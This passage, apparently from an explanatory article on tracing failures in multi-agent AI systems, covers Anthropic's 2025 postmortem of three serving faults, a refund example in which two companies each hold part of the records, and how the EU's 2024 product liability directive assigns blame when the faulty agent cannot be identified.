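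Replaying a failed run can hide the cause if a model substitution went unnoticed. Suppose the planner requests a strong model, but a fallback sends the request to a weaker one, which makes a mistake. If the strong model answers during the replay, the step succeeds and the original failure looks random.

Comparing failure rates can also mislead. If the weaker model fails on 8% of its requests and the stronger one on 2%, the weaker model may be more prone to failure, or the safeguards may be sending it harder requests. An engineer can separate these explanations by sending the same requests to both models, if the safeguards let the stronger one answer.

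### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Sometimes the right model answers and something in the provider's own servers is wrong. This happened to Anthropic in August and September 2025. In early August, some users began to report that Claude's answers had become worse. At first Anthropic could not tell these reports from the usual variation in feedback. By late August they had become frequent enough for an investigation, and engineers found three separate faults, which Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes:

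| Fault | Began | What happened | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 4 September, with the rollout continuing after that |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | A wrong setting made unlikely tokens probable, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or code might contain obvious errors | 2 September |
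| Faulty token selection | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates) | New code triggered a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

Misrouting initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Routing was "sticky", so a user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server, and one user could have repeated problems while another noticed none. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

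Finding the causes took weeks for several reasons. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed contradictory. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

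The token-selection fault was especially hard to diagnose because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The fault was also hard to attribute to one cause, because it required both a bug in the compiler for Google's TPU chips and the removal of a workaround that had been hiding that bug. Engineers had added the workaround in December 2024 for a related problem, then removed it in August 2025 when they fixed what they believed was the root cause.

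The repairs did not settle which faults had affected Sonnet 4. Anthropic believed the token-selection fault might have, but could not reproduce it there and reversed the change anyway. A bad answer from Sonnet 4 in the last days of August could therefore have come from any of the three faults or from an ordinary model mistake, and a customer's trace would probably have shown the expected model name each time. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models only on 12 September, in its status report *Model output quality* (2025), so a customer who had checked a few days earlier would have wrongly ruled it out.

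These faults were all in one provider's service, and the investigators had far more access than a customer would. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, which should shorten the delay. A customer can do something similar by sending a fixed set of test requests every day, although a drop in scores would show only that something had changed.

### When two companies hold the evidence

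In the refund example, the payment company keeps its internal spans to itself. That wouldn't matter much if it had only promised to pay what the shop requested. But suppose its contract also says that it will hold any refund above 15% of the order for a person to review. The €80 refund was 20% of the order, and nobody held it. Each company has part of the explanation:

| Question | Shop's records | Payment company's records |
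|---|---|---|
| Why was the amount €80? | Note N-77 and the planner's calculation | Nothing |
| What did the request contain? | The text that the shop sent | The text that arrived |
| Did the 15% check run? | Nothing | The rule, its version and its result |
| What happened to the payment? | The reply "€80 paid" | The calls to the bank, with any retries |

The check may have been switched off, or it may have failed. It may also have had nothing to compare the refund amount with, because the shop's request left out the order total. That last possibility would move much of the blame back to the shop, and it can only be confirmed by comparing both companies' records.

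A shared trace ID, or the refund number R-20418, would let each company find its own records of the payment, but it would not give either company a right to see the other's records.

Agent identifiers would help show which agent replied. OpenTelemetry has attributes for an agent's ID and version, but their values are ordinary text that the application supplies. A digital signature on each message would be better evidence of which company sent it, though it wouldn't prove which model or prompt produced it.

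The most useful remedy is probably a contract that gives access to logs. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, advises companies to check whether their supplier agreements provide the information they may need to defend a claim. For agents, such an agreement could specify which records each side keeps and for how long, who may read them, and how quickly each side must hand them over.

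The payment company would have reasonable objections to sharing its logs. They contain bank details, and in Anthropic's case privacy rules slowed an investigation even within one company. Its rules for spotting suspicious refunds are also a trade secret, and leaking them would help fraudsters. The company could share only the spans for R-20418, with the version and result of the check but not its logic. Alternatively, an independent reviewer could read everything and answer a few questions that both companies had agreed on. In either case, the shop has to trust that nobody left out anything important.

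None of this is worth the cost for a single €40 loss. The two companies would do better to agree beforehand on who pays for each kind of mistake.

### Liability when the cause is uncertain

A court may have to decide who pays even if no expert can identify the faulty component. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which replaces the Product Liability Directive of 1985, governs some of these cases in the EU. It makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they took reasonable care. Software counts as a product, including software that runs in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

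The refund falls outside these rules, which cover death and injury, damage to property other than property used only for work, and the loss of private data. The recitals (the explanatory introduction) of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) state that a purely financial loss does not create liability by itself. Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* notes that the rules also don't help companies sue, so the shop would have to rely on its contract with the payment company. People who lose money through their own agents may also get no help from the directive. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses.

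A flood is a better example. Suppose a company sells a home assistant made up of several agents, one of them from an outside supplier. The assistant leaves a valve open, and water ruins €30,000 worth of a customer's belongings. The logs don't show whether the company's planner gave a bad instruction or the supplier's agent misread a good one. The customer's case could proceed like this:

1. The customer sues the company that made the assistant. Its liability extends to defective components that it integrated into the product, so the customer doesn't need to know which agent failed.
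2. The customer presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as traces, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and can require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.
3. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. It also does so if the customer shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.
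4. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of that defect.
5. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the customer needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions, and good traces may be its best means of doing so.

If the supplier's agent was defective and made the assistant defective, the supplier is liable too. The customer can then claim the full €30,000 from either company under a rule called joint and several liability. The company that pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. This leaves mainly the companies to deal with the uncertainty about which agent failed, which seems fair because they hold the records and chose to work together. Their contract can't limit what they owe the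 customer.

The supplier escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the assistant's design or from instructions the assistant's manufacturer gave the supplier. To use this defence, it would need records of exactly what it received.

Silent substitution of a model probably wouldn't excuse the assistant's manufacturer. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect came from a software update within its control, including one it authorised someone else to supply. If the manufacturer let a model provider replace the model behind a general name, a court could well treat the replacement as such an update.

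Agents that find each other during a run are harder to classify. According to the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible. If an assistant picks an unknown agent from that agent's A2A card, the agent might therefore be a component outside the control of the assistant's manufacturer. The manufacturer could still be liable if the assistant itself was unsafe, because courts must consider the foreseeable effects of connected products.

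The time limits for suing are much longer than the period for which most tracing tools keep data. A person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the right normally ends ten years after the product went on sale. The disclosure rule covers evidence at the defendant's disposal, so it's unclear how courts will treat traces that a company deleted on schedule. Even if courts accept the deletion, a company without traces would have trouble rebutting a presumption.

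#### Status in December 2026

EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that go on sale or into service after 8 December, while the 1985 rules continue to apply to older ones. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany has since finished. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. Customers in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on older rules until national law changes.

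The national laws should be nearly identical, but Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties". Customers in Finland and Sweden might obtain a presumption more easily, unless a court decides that the difference breaks EU law.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such rules, prompted partly by recent incidents with AI agents and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies behind an AI system. In October, members of the European Parliament were divided over reviving the rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).
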